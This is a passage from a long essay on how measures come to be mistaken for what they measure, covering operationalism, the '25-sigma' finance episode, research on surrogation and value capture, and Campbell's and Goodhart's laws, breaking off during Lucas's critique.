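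The comparison with atoms suggests that the case for *g* lacks independent lines of evidence. Perrin could estimate Avogadro's number from grains of resin, while other physicists estimated it from radioactivity. As Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can identify most latent variables only through the scores that those variables are supposed to explain. Correlations between more tests won't fix this, however many people take them, but evidence about the mental processes that produce the scores might. Until then, neither Gould nor his opponents have shown whether *g* is real.

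### Defining the gap away

Operationalism offers a way out of the dispute by defining a concept by how it is measured. If intelligence is the test score, nobody can confuse the two. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, though he meant this narrow definition as a starting point for research. Four years later, the physicist Percy Bridgman generalised the idea in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, writing that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps used to measure it.

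Bridgman had practical reasons to ask what a measurement means. He produced pressures in his laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to work out what a figure for pressure could mean there. He faced the same question with length, because people measure a field with a ruler but the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman thought these were, strictly, two concepts, but he let physicists use one word for both as long as the methods agreed wherever both could be used.

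Schools could have used that condition, because the five reading tests that Keenan and colleagues compared often disagreed. Bridgman would have told the tests' users to stop treating them as interchangeable. But his full doctrine, operationalism, goes much further and removes the distinction between a measure and what it measures. If each test defines its own concept, none of the five can be wrong about any child. Nor could anyone say that drilling at a school like Tyler Heights raised scores more than it raised reading ability, since there would be no reading ability apart from the scores.

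The philosopher Donald Gillies raised a similar objection. If the method defines the concept, asking whether the method is valid is pointless, yet scientists ask this all the time and improve their instruments as a result. Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with a separate concept of length or temperature for each method of measuring it, when scientists want a few concepts that connect many phenomena. Borsboom and colleagues show that this happens even in a test with three questions. The first two questions make up one test and the last two another, so an operationalist has to say that they measure different things, and can't even suggest that all three questions measure the same ability.

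By the middle of the twentieth century most philosophers had rejected operationalism as a theory of meaning, and Bridgman himself conceded that his famous sentence went too far. Psychologists kept a milder version. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, defined hunger as the time since an animal last ate, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. Other researchers can see from a definition like this what he did, and can replace it when they find a better one.

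### Twenty-five standard deviations

Operationalists thought about what their numbers meant, but people in finance have sometimes kept using a model while market moves were inconsistent with it. By August 2007, a large hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs had lost 27 percent of its value that year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained that the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

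A standard deviation measures the typical size of a day's gain or loss. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often losses of various sizes would occur if they followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), as classic option-pricing models assume.

| Loss, in standard deviations | Expected frequency, at 250 trading days a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | One day in 44 |
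| 3 | One day in 741, or about 3 years |
| 4 | One day in 126 years |
| 5 | One day in about 14,000 years |
| 7 | One day in about 3 billion years |
| 25 | One day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

The probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss on a given day is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. Dowd and colleagues compare this to winning a lottery with odds of 1 in 2.5 million 21 or 22 times in a row. Commentators in 2007 had said that such a day comes once in 100,000 years, but that is the frequency of a loss of a little over five standard deviations.

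The tiny probability doesn't refute the model by itself, because rare events can still happen. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the event would be if the model were wrong. Statisticians often describe markets with fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme days are less rare. Under one common choice, Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations has a probability of about 2 in a million, or one day in roughly 2,000 years. Suppose an investor was almost sure of the bell curve and gave the fat-tailed alternative only one chance in a million. After a single such day, Bayes's rule would put the odds at about 10¹²⁵ to 1 in favour of the alternative, which is enough to overturn any reasonable prior confidence in the bell curve.

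Dowd and colleagues consider the defence that real losses have fat tails, but call it irrelevant because moving the decimal point in the probability a hundred places still leaves an absurdly small number. They dismiss it too quickly, because a fat-tailed model can move the decimal point more than 130 places, changing the estimate from never to once in a couple of millennia. That difference matters to anyone deciding how much money to hold in reserve, but it doesn't justify the original model.

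Fat tails alone don't explain several such days in a row either. *Critical Market Crashes* examines the 14 largest runs of losses in the Dow Jones index in the twentieth century, and nine of them lasted four days or more. In the worst, in October 1987, the index fell 30.7 percent in four trading days, including a fall of 22.6 percent in one day. That record was already public when Viniar spoke 20 years later. Bad days tend to come together, so a model that treats each day as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of a bad week.

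The "25" also depends on the model. It is the day's loss divided by the typical move, which somebody has to estimate, perhaps from a quiet period. If the typical move was really ten times larger than the estimate, Viniar saw losses of 2.5 standard deviations, which would occur about once in 161 trading days even under the bell curve. His remark may have been a fair report of how badly the models had failed. He added that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be", which is the right conclusion. It would be a mistake to take his first remark as a claim of extraordinary bad luck and keep using the same models.

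### Leaving model-land

Thompson and Smith call the place where such mistakes happen "model-land". In model-land, people test simulations against other simulations and assume that something that happens in 5 percent of the runs has a 5 percent chance of happening in reality. They cannot even describe an event that the model cannot produce, which Thompson and Smith call a Big Surprise. Before 2007, many central banks used economic models that had no financial sector. That omission may have been harmless for other questions, but the models could not be used to estimate the risk of a banking collapse because one could not occur in them.

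Thompson and Smith think that adding what a model left out often fails to fix it. A small error in a model's structure can grow until the forecast is worthless, even if the starting point is exactly right. Suppose a modeller believes that each value *x* in a process is followed by 4*x*(1 − *x*), but the true rule also multiplies the result by (1 − 0.01*x*), a change of at most 1 percent. Starting from 0.3, the model gives 0.994 after three steps and the true rule gives 0.988. After six steps, the model gives 0.32 and the true rule gives 0.58. In systems like this, adding realistic detail can make the forecasts worse, and the modellers end up rather like the cartographers in Borges's story.

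Thompson and Smith list signs that someone is living in model-land, such as looking for one model to answer every question, refusing to believe in anything the model has not produced, and treating every failure, however large, as a reason to extend the model. People are closer to leaving it if they distinguish a real quantity from the model variable with the same name and worry about how likely a Big Surprise is. A team also has little reason to take its current model's probabilities literally if it would build a different model with a hundred times the resources.

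For what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks, forecasters can find out how far ahead a model is worth using by making hundreds of predictions and checking each one against what later happens. A forecaster can run a detailed weather model a year ahead, but the result is less informative than the historical range of temperatures for that date.

Climate-like tasks offer no such record, because the event is too far in the future or will happen only once. For these tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts state how much they trust the model and why. Their example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gave a range containing 90 percent of its climate models' simulated results for global temperature in 2100. The report gave the real temperature only about a two-thirds chance of falling in that range, which raised the chance of an outcome outside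 it from 10 percent to about 33 percent.

Nobody can check that two-thirds before 2100, and some of the scientists who chose it had worked on the models, so a sceptic may wonder why their judgement deserves more trust than their simulations. Thompson and Smith answer that judgement is unavoidable. Reporting the 90 percent unchanged is also a judgement, because it assumes that the structure of the models is perfect, which no climate scientist believes.

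Sometimes it is right not to use a model at all. Thompson and Smith advise a network of humanitarian agencies that takes up to 72 hours to release money after an alert. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reliable several days ahead, so the agencies can act on them. Thompson and Smith expect that forecasts for other hazards and places will sometimes contain almost no information. In those cases, they plan to tell the agencies to decide on other grounds, even if the forecast is the best available.

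## Why do people come to treat a measure as the thing measured?

A branch manager who wants satisfied customers would struggle to say how satisfied they are this week, but she can read the latest survey score in a second. Research on surrogation starts from this difference in effort. A less innocent explanation is that many people who try to raise a score are paid for it, and may understand perfectly well what it leaves out. Some organisations also keep basing decisions on a measure for reasons that have little to do with what employees believe.

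### Answering an easier question

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. They called this attribute substitution. It happens when the quality people are judging is hard to assess, a related quality comes easily to mind, and they don't think slowly and critically enough to catch the swap.

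In a 1973 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, students read a sketch of Tom W., a tidy-minded graduate student with little sympathy for other people and a taste for science-fiction ideas. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying them. The two average rankings correlated at .97. Likelihood also depends on how many students each field has, but the fields ranked as likely tended to be the small ones. The second group had apparently judged probability by resemblance.

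Tom's readers had to think of resemblance themselves, but the branch manager sees the survey score on her screen, and her employer has told her that it stands for customer satisfaction. This makes it easier for her to substitute the score for satisfaction. It also makes relying on the score more reasonable, because the score does carry information about satisfaction.

Suppose a manager's customer survey score is typically off by 5 points, her own impression of her customers is typically off by 15, and the two errors are unrelated. The best combined estimate weights each source by one over its squared error, which is 1/25 for the score and 1/225 for her impression. The score should therefore get 90 percent of the weight, and a manager who relies mostly on it is reasoning well. She surrogates if she gives it all the weight, or if she keeps giving it 90 percent after her staff start coaching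 customers on how to fill in the survey. If the coaching raises the score's typical error to 15, the score should get only half the weight.

### Working for points

People can also pursue a stand-in they would never mistake for the real thing. *Medium maximization* (2003), by Christopher Hsee and three colleagues, is about tokens, such as points, whose only value is what people can exchange them for. In one study, the researchers offered students either six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Vanilla is generally the more popular flavour, and about three quarters of the students chose the shorter task.

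Other students had the same choice, except that the tasks earned points they could exchange for ice cream. Six minutes of work earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 for pistachio. This time, more than half chose the longer task, working longer for what most people would consider the worse ice cream.

Hsee and colleagues argue that a medium, such as points that people exchange for rewards, can create an illusion of advantage, because 100 points look better than 60 even when they buy nothing better. A medium can also create an illusion of certainty, as when a shop guarantees customers points that they can spend only on raffle tickets. In an illusion of linearity, points rise steadily with effort, but each additional point brings less benefit. If each hour of work earns ten points, and the first ten buy lunch but the next ten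 buy only a second dessert, the second hour looks as worthwhile as the first.

The students had no salary or bonus at stake, so ordinary self-interest can't explain the switch. They might have read the points as they would a price, and inferred that an ice cream that required 100 points must be better than one that required 60. That inference would be sensible for an unfamiliar wine but is less so for ice cream, since most students know whether they like pistachio.

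### What happens when the measure pays

Accounting researchers applied the question to the workplace, adapting the word "surrogate" from Yuji Ijiri, an accounting theorist who used it for anything that conveys information about the state of something else. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) drew on attribute substitution to predict that managers would surrogate (treat a measure as the strategic aim itself) most when their pay depended on a single measure of that aim, and less when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. Having several measures makes any one of them a less obvious substitute for the aim.

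A manager who knows that a survey score is not the same thing as customer satisfaction might behave in the same way. Suppose one plan would raise a shop's survey score by 10 points but lower its index of repeat purchases by 5, while another would raise both by 4. If her bonus depends on the survey alone, she earns more from the first plan. If it depends on the average of the two measures, the first plan raises that average by only 2.5 points and the second raises it by 4, so she switches to the second, even though her understanding of customer satisfaction has not changed.

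The same ambiguity affects an experiment in Akinyele's *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (2019). He recruited 80 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and asked each to play the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. The city wanted to spend less on chemicals, and a consultant had proposed nine alternatives, all of acceptable water quality. But the savings came with more microorganisms in the water, which could seriously affect the very young, the very old and the ill. Half the participants received a fixed five dollars on top of a participation fee. The other half received 20 percent of whatever they saved the plant, converted from an imaginary currency.

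On the scale of nine alternatives, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Akinyele interprets this as surrogation and suggests inattentional blindness as the mechanism, in which people concentrating on one thing fail to see another in plain view. But a participant who saw the danger could still have taken the money, particularly since nobody would drink the water. The experiment shows that a bonus changes what people choose, but it cannot show whether they lost sight of water quality.

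Akinyele also varied the culture of the imaginary city council. In one version, the council was rigid and wanted maximum savings regardless of the consultant's warning. In the other, it was flexible and considered warnings. The averages were 6.03 alternatives with the rigid council and 5.58 with the flexible one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only 40 people in each group, the experiment would often have missed a real difference of less than about one and a half alternatives, so it doesn't rule out an effect of culture.

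Researchers sometimes describe people as confusing a measure with the thing measured when those people probably know the difference, which makes the confusion harder to explain. Akinyele gives the example of lecturers who raise their students' grades near the end of term to get better evaluations, and says that they have substituted the evaluations for teaching effectiveness. But these lecturers presumably know that a generous grade doesn't teach anyone anything, and are working for the score, like the staff at Tyler Heights.

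### Telling confusion from self-interest

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change what the money depends on.

| What the participant's pay depends on | What a clear-headed, self-interested person does | What a person who confuses the measure with the construct does |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | Pursues the measure | Pursues the measure |
| Neither | Has no financial reason to favour the measure | Pursues the measure |
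| The construct | Pursues the construct | Pursues the measure and loses money |

Akinyele's bonus belongs in the top row, where both kinds of people do the same thing. The bottom row is the most informative, provided that participants know how they will be paid and can see where the measure and the construct differ. Incentive pay strengthened the tendency to favour the measure but was not its only source. In the 2012 experiments, participants reportedly still favoured the measure without incentive pay, and even when maximising it meant giving up money.

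Paul Black, Tom Meservy, William Tayler and Jeffrey Williams concentrated on the middle row. In *Surrogation*, they report that the mere presence of a measure is enough to lead managers to treat it as the thing measured, even when no pay depends on it. This is hard to attribute to greed, but it may still be a reasonable response to an employer. People who see one aspect of their work on a dashboard may infer that their boss cares about it most, and they will often be right. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling participants that a computer had picked the displayed measure at random. If they still favoured it, they could not be reading it as an instruction.

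Self-interest may also lead people to confuse a measure with the thing measured. Jeremiah Bentley, an accounting researcher, found in experiments published in 2019 that pay for a single measure led people to distort their decisions in its favour, and that these people then came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the outcome. He suggests that they were reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. The effect was larger in people with a strong preference for consistency. When Bentley let participants explain their decisions in writing, they distorted them less and were less prone to treat the measure as the thing measured.

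If Bentley is right, whether a manager is greedy or confused may change over time. The manager might begin by pushing the survey score for the bonus, and a year later sincerely defend it as the best guide to what customers want. Removing the bonus then would not restore the manager's earlier belief.

The best-known business case shows how easily the explanations are confused. UNSW Business School's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* blames surrogation for the 3.5 million unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo. The American bank tracked the number of accounts per customer as part of its strategy of selling more to each one. The paper describes surrogation as an unconscious bias that leads good people to do the wrong thing. This poorly describes an employee who opens an account without telling the customer. Such an employee can hardly believe that a secret account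 strengthens the customer's relationship with the bank, and staff were under heavy pressure to meet sales quotas. Senior managers who saw only the rising totals are more likely to have honestly mistaken the number of accounts for the strength of customer relationships.

Together, the experiments make a fair case that people confuse measures with what they measure, even without financial incentives. They are weaker evidence of how much of the damage in real companies this confusion causes. Tayler co-authored several of the main studies, so work by independent groups would add a good deal. Most participants also made brief decisions about imaginary firms. A manager who has dealt with the same customers for ten years has much more evidence about them than a survey score, but ten years of bonuses tied to that score could also strengthen the confusion.

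### Does thinking harder help?

If surrogation is a mental shortcut, people should do less of it when they think more. *Surrogation* gives some evidence that treating the measure as the construct takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. Black and his colleagues later worked with a neuroscientist to look for this difference in the brain. For *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (*Management Science*, 2024), they used a scanner that tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation.

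The result about concrete words fits attribute substitution, which requires the measure to be easier to grasp than the thing measured. But we would expect "survey score" to be more concrete than "delight our customers" anyway, and the result does not show anyone swapping one for the other. The result about effort is more relevant, but it is a correlation. Careful people may both take longer and surrogate less, in which case telling a hasty manager to slow down might achieve little.

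An earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt that effort alone prevents surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less if they had helped to choose the strategy, but not if they had only deliberated about it, which surprised the researchers. They conclude that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to mitigate surrogation. That conclusion seems stronger than their comparison supports, especially as later work has found other remedies.

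Whether people treat a measure as the thing measured may depend on what they think about. A manager can spend an hour debating whether to compete on service or on price without asking how well a survey captures good service. Letting managers modify their measures raises that question directly. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang, 2023) compared fixed systems of performance measures with flexible ones, which managers could modify as circumstances changed, and varied how quickly the business environment was changing. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was more dynamic and when the investment decisions had opportunity costs, meaning that choosing one investment ruled out the benefits of another.

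UNSW Business School illustrates the idea with a carmaker that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. If customers start to care more about after-sales service, managers in a flexible system can add a measure of service. The researchers think the benefit comes from inviting managers to ask whether a measure is still appropriate, which reminds them that the measure and the strategy are different things.

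The article recommends more flexibility for organisations generally, but the experiment supports a narrower recommendation, since the benefit appeared under particular conditions. Letting managers revise the measures that determine their own bonuses may help those who are honestly confused find a better measure of innovation, but it also lets cynical managers choose one that is easier to push up.

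### When following the rule becomes the purpose

All these remedies assume that the company wants its managers to look past the measure, but some executives don't want that. The accounting researchers Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 executives and middle managers and found that top management deliberately designed dashboards so that managers below would treat the measures as the strategy. An executive who has already decided what the company needs may not want each branch manager to interpret it differently. In a follow-up study, managers who used well-designed dashboards tended to think that they and their organisations performed better. However, the managers were rating themselves, and people who treat the measures as the strategy are not the best judges of whether the strategy is working.

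The sociologist Robert Merton described the general pattern in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. A large organisation needs its officials to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them with steady promotion and a pension. To be safe, it encourages more devotion to the rules than the work requires. Officials come to value the rules for their own sake rather than as means to a purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The discipline that makes the organisation efficient in ordinary cases then makes it inefficient in unusual ones, because officials cannot adapt to a case that nobody imagined when the rules were written.

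Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American expedition in a ship that flew the American flag. Five years of residence is a proxy for attachment to the country, and officials disqualified Balchen for a trip that was evidence of his attachment.

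The ruling can also be explained without attribute substitution. The officials may have seen its absurdity and applied the rule anyway, because that was safer for them than making an exception. Merton thought that officials' attachment to rules usually becomes sincere, but he was offering a theory with illustrations and had no measurements of what officials felt. He also acknowledged, though his readers often forget it, that rules that ignore the particular case protect applicants from officials who would otherwise favour their friends. If officials were free to make exceptions, they could grant one to a famous pilot and refuse one to an unpopular immigrant.

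### Why outsiders prefer a number

Merton looked at officials inside the organisation, while the historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), asked why people outside it so often demand numbers. Porter argues that the appeal of numbers has more to do with distance and distrust than with accuracy. People who know an expert well may accept the expert's judgement. Strangers and opponents have no reason to, but they can check whether someone followed a rule for calculating a figure. Porter calls this reliance on rules mechanical objectivity. Such a calculation can be useful in a dispute even if it isn't true, as long as everyone who does it gets the same result.

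Experts who are secure in their position tend to resist rules that would replace their judgement. In 1853, a British parliamentary committee wanted a standard public test of whether life insurance companies were sound. Leading actuaries told the committee that no formula could replace the judgement of an experienced and honest professional. They had a point, since a company's soundness depends on the kinds of people it insures and how it invests, but they also had an interest in remaining indispensable.

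Porter argues that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, began to calculate benefits more strictly because it was under attack. He describes quantification as a way of "making decisions without seeming to decide". A 1936 law allowed the federal government to pay for flood control only if the benefits exceeded the costs, whoever received them. While few people challenged the Corps, its engineers could estimate benefits fairly loosely. Then railways and electricity companies attacked its projects, and rival agencies calculated benefits by different methods. By 1950 the agencies had drafted common rules for cost-benefit analysis, including ways to put a price on things that nobody buys or sells.

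People who know a measure's faults keep using it partly because they can show it to others. A principal who closes a reading programme because of low scores can show the scores to angry parents, but if she closes it because she sat in on the lessons and found them poor, the parents have to take her word for it. She may therefore cite the scores even if she is more confident in what she saw. After enough meetings of this kind, only the scores appear in the minutes, and a successor who never saw the lessons will find no other reason given for the school's decisions.

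The outsiders in Porter's history had some reason to insist on a common rule. Expert judgement can rest on favouritism or laziness as well as wisdom, and people who live far from a proposed dam but pay taxes for it need some protection from engineers who are inclined to build dams. But somebody still has to decide which benefits the rule counts and what they are worth, and those decisions are harder to see once they are part of a formula.

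### Nguyen's argument about value capture

In the cases so far, people pursued a measure because they misunderstood it or because someone else required them to. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with people who come to adopt a measure as their own goal, which he calls value capture in a 2024 paper of that name.

Nguyen begins with people whose values are rich, subtle and often unfinished. Someone might take up walking for health, quiet and a friend's company, without being able to say exactly how much each matters. They then enter a setting that offers a simpler version of the value, usually a number, such as the step count on a fitness tracker. Capture occurs when the simple version, unaltered, comes to dominate the person's reasoning about that part of life. The walker now turns down a slow stroll with the friend because a brisk walk alone would add more steps.

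Nguyen thinks people tend to adopt the simple version because it is clear. It is easier to tell whether you reached 10,000 steps than whether you had a good walk. A number is also easier to defend to other people, who can compare totals but can't share the walker's experience. Here he draws on Porter's point that strangers can use the same number because it leaves out context that only some of them would understand. A teacher's written comments on an essay contain more information than a grade, but a university can't average them with the comments of 30 other teachers.

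Nguyen thinks capture first harms the activity itself. People who talk online to understand each other, and then start talking for likes, are doing something different and probably worth less. Capture also harms their autonomy. Working out exactly what one cares about is a lifelong task, and people normally revise their answers as they find out what leaves them satisfied or empty. Captured people hand this task to an institution, which Nguyen compares to buying values off the rack. The institution needs a measure that is the same for everyone and easy to add up, so it can't fit the measure to any one of them.

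People can adopt ready-made values from a measure, as some do with step counts. The target of 10,000 steps goes back to a pedometer that a Japanese company began selling in 1965 under a name meaning "10,000-step meter". A walker who feels that a day of 9,000 steps was a failure has adopted a standard that came from a product name.

Value capture differs from surrogation because the walker need not believe that steps are health. It also differs from responding to pay, since an academic who counts her publications only to keep her job, and resents it, still has her own values. Value capture can occur even when the measure stays accurate. A tracker can count steps just as accurately after its owner has become obsessed with them, despite the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's slogan that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.

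In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems that are a delight in games can be so deadening at work. Players take on a game's aim voluntarily and for a limited time. Someone who spends the evening ruthlessly trying to bankrupt her friends at a board game drops that aim when the game ends, and if she didn't enjoy the game, she can pick another next week. The score has served its purpose by giving her an absorbing evening. An employee can't put away a performance rating or swap it for one that makes the work more interesting.

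### What shared measures make possible

One reply to Nguyen is that nobody designs their values alone. People take them from parents, religions and professions, often gratefully. Nguyen can answer that a value such as "be kind" leaves each person who adopts it to work out what it requires, while a step count leaves no room for interpretation. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. Some religious rules are as exact as any metric, and many people who keep them say they value them partly for their exactness.

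A simple measure can also help people act on a value they have neglected. Dena Bravata and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of pedometers in 2007. In the randomised trials, people who used one walked about 2,500 steps a day more than those who did not, and having a step goal was an important predictor of the increase. For someone who vaguely meant to exercise and never did, a ready-made goal may be a considerable improvement. However, Jordan Etkin reported six experiments in 2016 in which measuring an activity could lead people to do more of it but enjoy it less. That supports Nguyen's worry about what happens to the activity, although enjoying it less is not in itself a change of values. Better health may have made up for any enjoyment the pedometer users lost, but these studies don't show which mattered more to them.

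The stronger reply is that a shared measure lets people make comparisons they otherwise couldn't. A school board can compare 50 schools by a common test, even a flawed one, but not by 50 principals' accounts of what makes each school special. Parents can use the same figures to show that one school is failing the kind of children another teaches well. A principal's richer description of her school may be more accurate, but it may also be an excuse. Nguyen sees the danger in the measure's failure to adapt to local circumstances, but a fixed measure also stops each school from choosing the standard that makes it look best. Chasing a proxy isn't always ruinous either, as Neth's model showed.

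Nguyen accepts that large institutions need measures of this kind, but he objects to people adopting them as their own standards. A teacher could report the scores to the board and still judge her own work by whether her pupils have started to read for pleasure. Some teachers manage this, like the one in Washington state who added two whole books to the prescribed course. It is much harder for a teacher whose pay, promotion and reputation among colleagues all depend on the scores.

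## What did Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas each claim?

When a teacher's pay depends on test scores, the scores may no longer measure what they did before. In the 1970s, three social scientists described problems of this kind. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, thought that using a number to make decisions corrupts both the number and the activity it monitors. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. Robert Lucas, an American economist, argued that when a policy changes, people's expectations change too, which alters the relations estimated under the old policy. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, although writers often cite the three as one idea.

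### Campbell's two laws

Campbell wanted governments to try out social programmes as experiments and drop the ones that failed. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he argued that such trials were rare partly because politicians promote reforms as though they were certain to work, and so have little to gain from an honest evaluation. He warned that if evaluators judged individual administrators as well as policies, the administrators would sabotage the measurements.

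Campbell gave the standard version in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), as two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Suppose a police force records 100 burglaries and solves 20, a rate of 20 percent. If officers don't record 20 of the complaints they cannot solve, the rate rises to 25 percent (20 out of 80), even though police work hasn't improved. They can also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence if he confesses to 15 other burglaries, which raises the original rate to 35 percent. Campbell cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found such bargains and believed that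 many of the confessions were false. Leaving out complaints corrupts only the indicator, but the bargain also corrupts the justice system, because a burglar gets a shorter sentence for admitting to more crimes and the police stop looking for the real culprits.

An indicator can distort work even if nobody falsifies it. Soviet factories with a target for the weight of nails made their largest ones, and those with a target for the number made their smallest. The reported totals could be accurate while builders went without the nails they needed.

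In Vietnam, the American military introduced the "body count" because earlier estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large and unverifiable. Counting only bodies left on the battlefield seemed more cautious. But the army also used the count to evaluate battalions, and Campbell writes that having bodies to count then became a military goal, sometimes in place of gaining territory. He also blames this for the My Lai massacre, which is more than he could show. Units throughout Vietnam felt the same pressure, so it cannot by itself explain why soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai.

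Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also named indicators that seemed fairly resistant to corruption, including the American cost-of-living index. That index is a problem for his first law, because the government has used it since 1975 to raise pensions automatically, and unions and employers have used it to set wages. It has probably resisted corruption because the officials who collect the prices gain nothing by changing them. Corruption may therefore depend less on how much people use an indicator than on whether those who can alter it benefit from doing so.

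### Goodhart's joke about money

Central banks in the 1970s wanted to control inflation, which responds to their decisions only after a long delay. Many therefore targeted the amount of money in the economy, which they hoped to manage more directly. Economists measure this amount with several different totals, called monetary aggregates. A narrow aggregate includes little more than cash and current accounts, while a broad one adds savings and other deposits. Goodhart recalls in a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, that each country tended to choose the aggregate with the most stable past relation to nominal income (national income in current prices), and hence to inflation.

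Suppose a country's nominal income has been three times its money stock for years, and the two now stand at £300 billion and £100 billion. A central bank that holds money growth to 6 percent can expect income to grow by about 6 percent. But if banks start to pay attractive interest on deposits, firms may move spare funds into them. Money might grow by 20 percent, to £120 billion, while income grows by 10 percent, to £330 billion. The ratio would fall from 3 to 2.75, and the central bank would no longer know what income to expect from a given amount of money.

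Something similar happened in Britain after 1971, when the Bank of England removed its ceilings on bank lending and encouraged banks to compete. Broad money grew by more than 20 percent a year in 1972 and 1973. At times, firms could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another. This increased the money stock without financing any spending.

Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia traces Goodhart's law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. His encyclopedia entry calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that it rested on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said that he was better known for it than for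 perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

Goodhart noticed that many of the relations between money and income had broken down by 1975. He conceded that the oil shock, a property crash and volatile interest rates would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the monetary aggregates that countries had chosen as targets.

The dates make this harder to interpret. Goodhart says that central banks increasingly adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s, but Argy, Brennan and Stevens, in a paper for a 1989 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, date the start to around 1975. Britain announced its first public target only in 1976. The Bank of England had used monetary relations as an internal guide before then, but announced targets could not have caused the collapse of those relations in 1972 and 1973.

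Chance may also have contributed, in a way Campbell had already explained. After a record 324 people died on Connecticut's roads in 1955, the governor cracked down on speeding. The next year 284 people died, and he credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell thought it had done some good, but he pointed out that an exceptionally bad year had probably prompted it, and a more ordinary year usually follows an exceptional one. Central banks similarly picked aggregates whose relation to income had looked exceptionally stable. Some of that stability was probably luck, so on average the relation would have weakened more for these aggregates than for others, even if nobody had tried to control them.

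Later British experience gives clearer evidence that control itself can break a relation. From the end of 1973, under a scheme known as the corset, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing bills that firms could sell to other investors, which let firms borrow without adding to the banks' deposits. The money figures therefore understated how much firms were borrowing. When the corset ended in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks, and the main measure of broad money jumped by about 5 percent in a month.

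By the late 1970s, the seven largest Western economies all had monetary targets. Argy and colleagues report that most of the countries they studied later changed the aggregate they targeted, and two abandoned targets. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." West Germany, however, kept its targets until it adopted the euro in 1999, so Goodhart's "tend to" is an important qualification.

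A relation can also fail without any attempt to exploit it. In Australia, M3, a broad measure of money, grew almost twice as fast in 1984/85 as the authorities had projected. Macfarlane and Stevens (1989), in *Overview*, say that banks were winning business from other lenders at the time. This moved money into M3 that it had not counted before, so its growth exaggerated the growth of lending as a whole. The authorities decided it would be wrong to tighten policy enough to bring M3 back to its projected path.

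### Lucas's argument about expectations

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies. Such a model has the form *y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ), where *y* describes the economy, *x* includes government policy, *ε* represents random shocks and *θ* is a set of numbers estimated from past data. Economists changed *x*, kept *θ* fixed and compared the results. Lucas objected that *θ* reflects people's decisions, which depend on how they expect *x* to behave, so *θ* can change when policy does.

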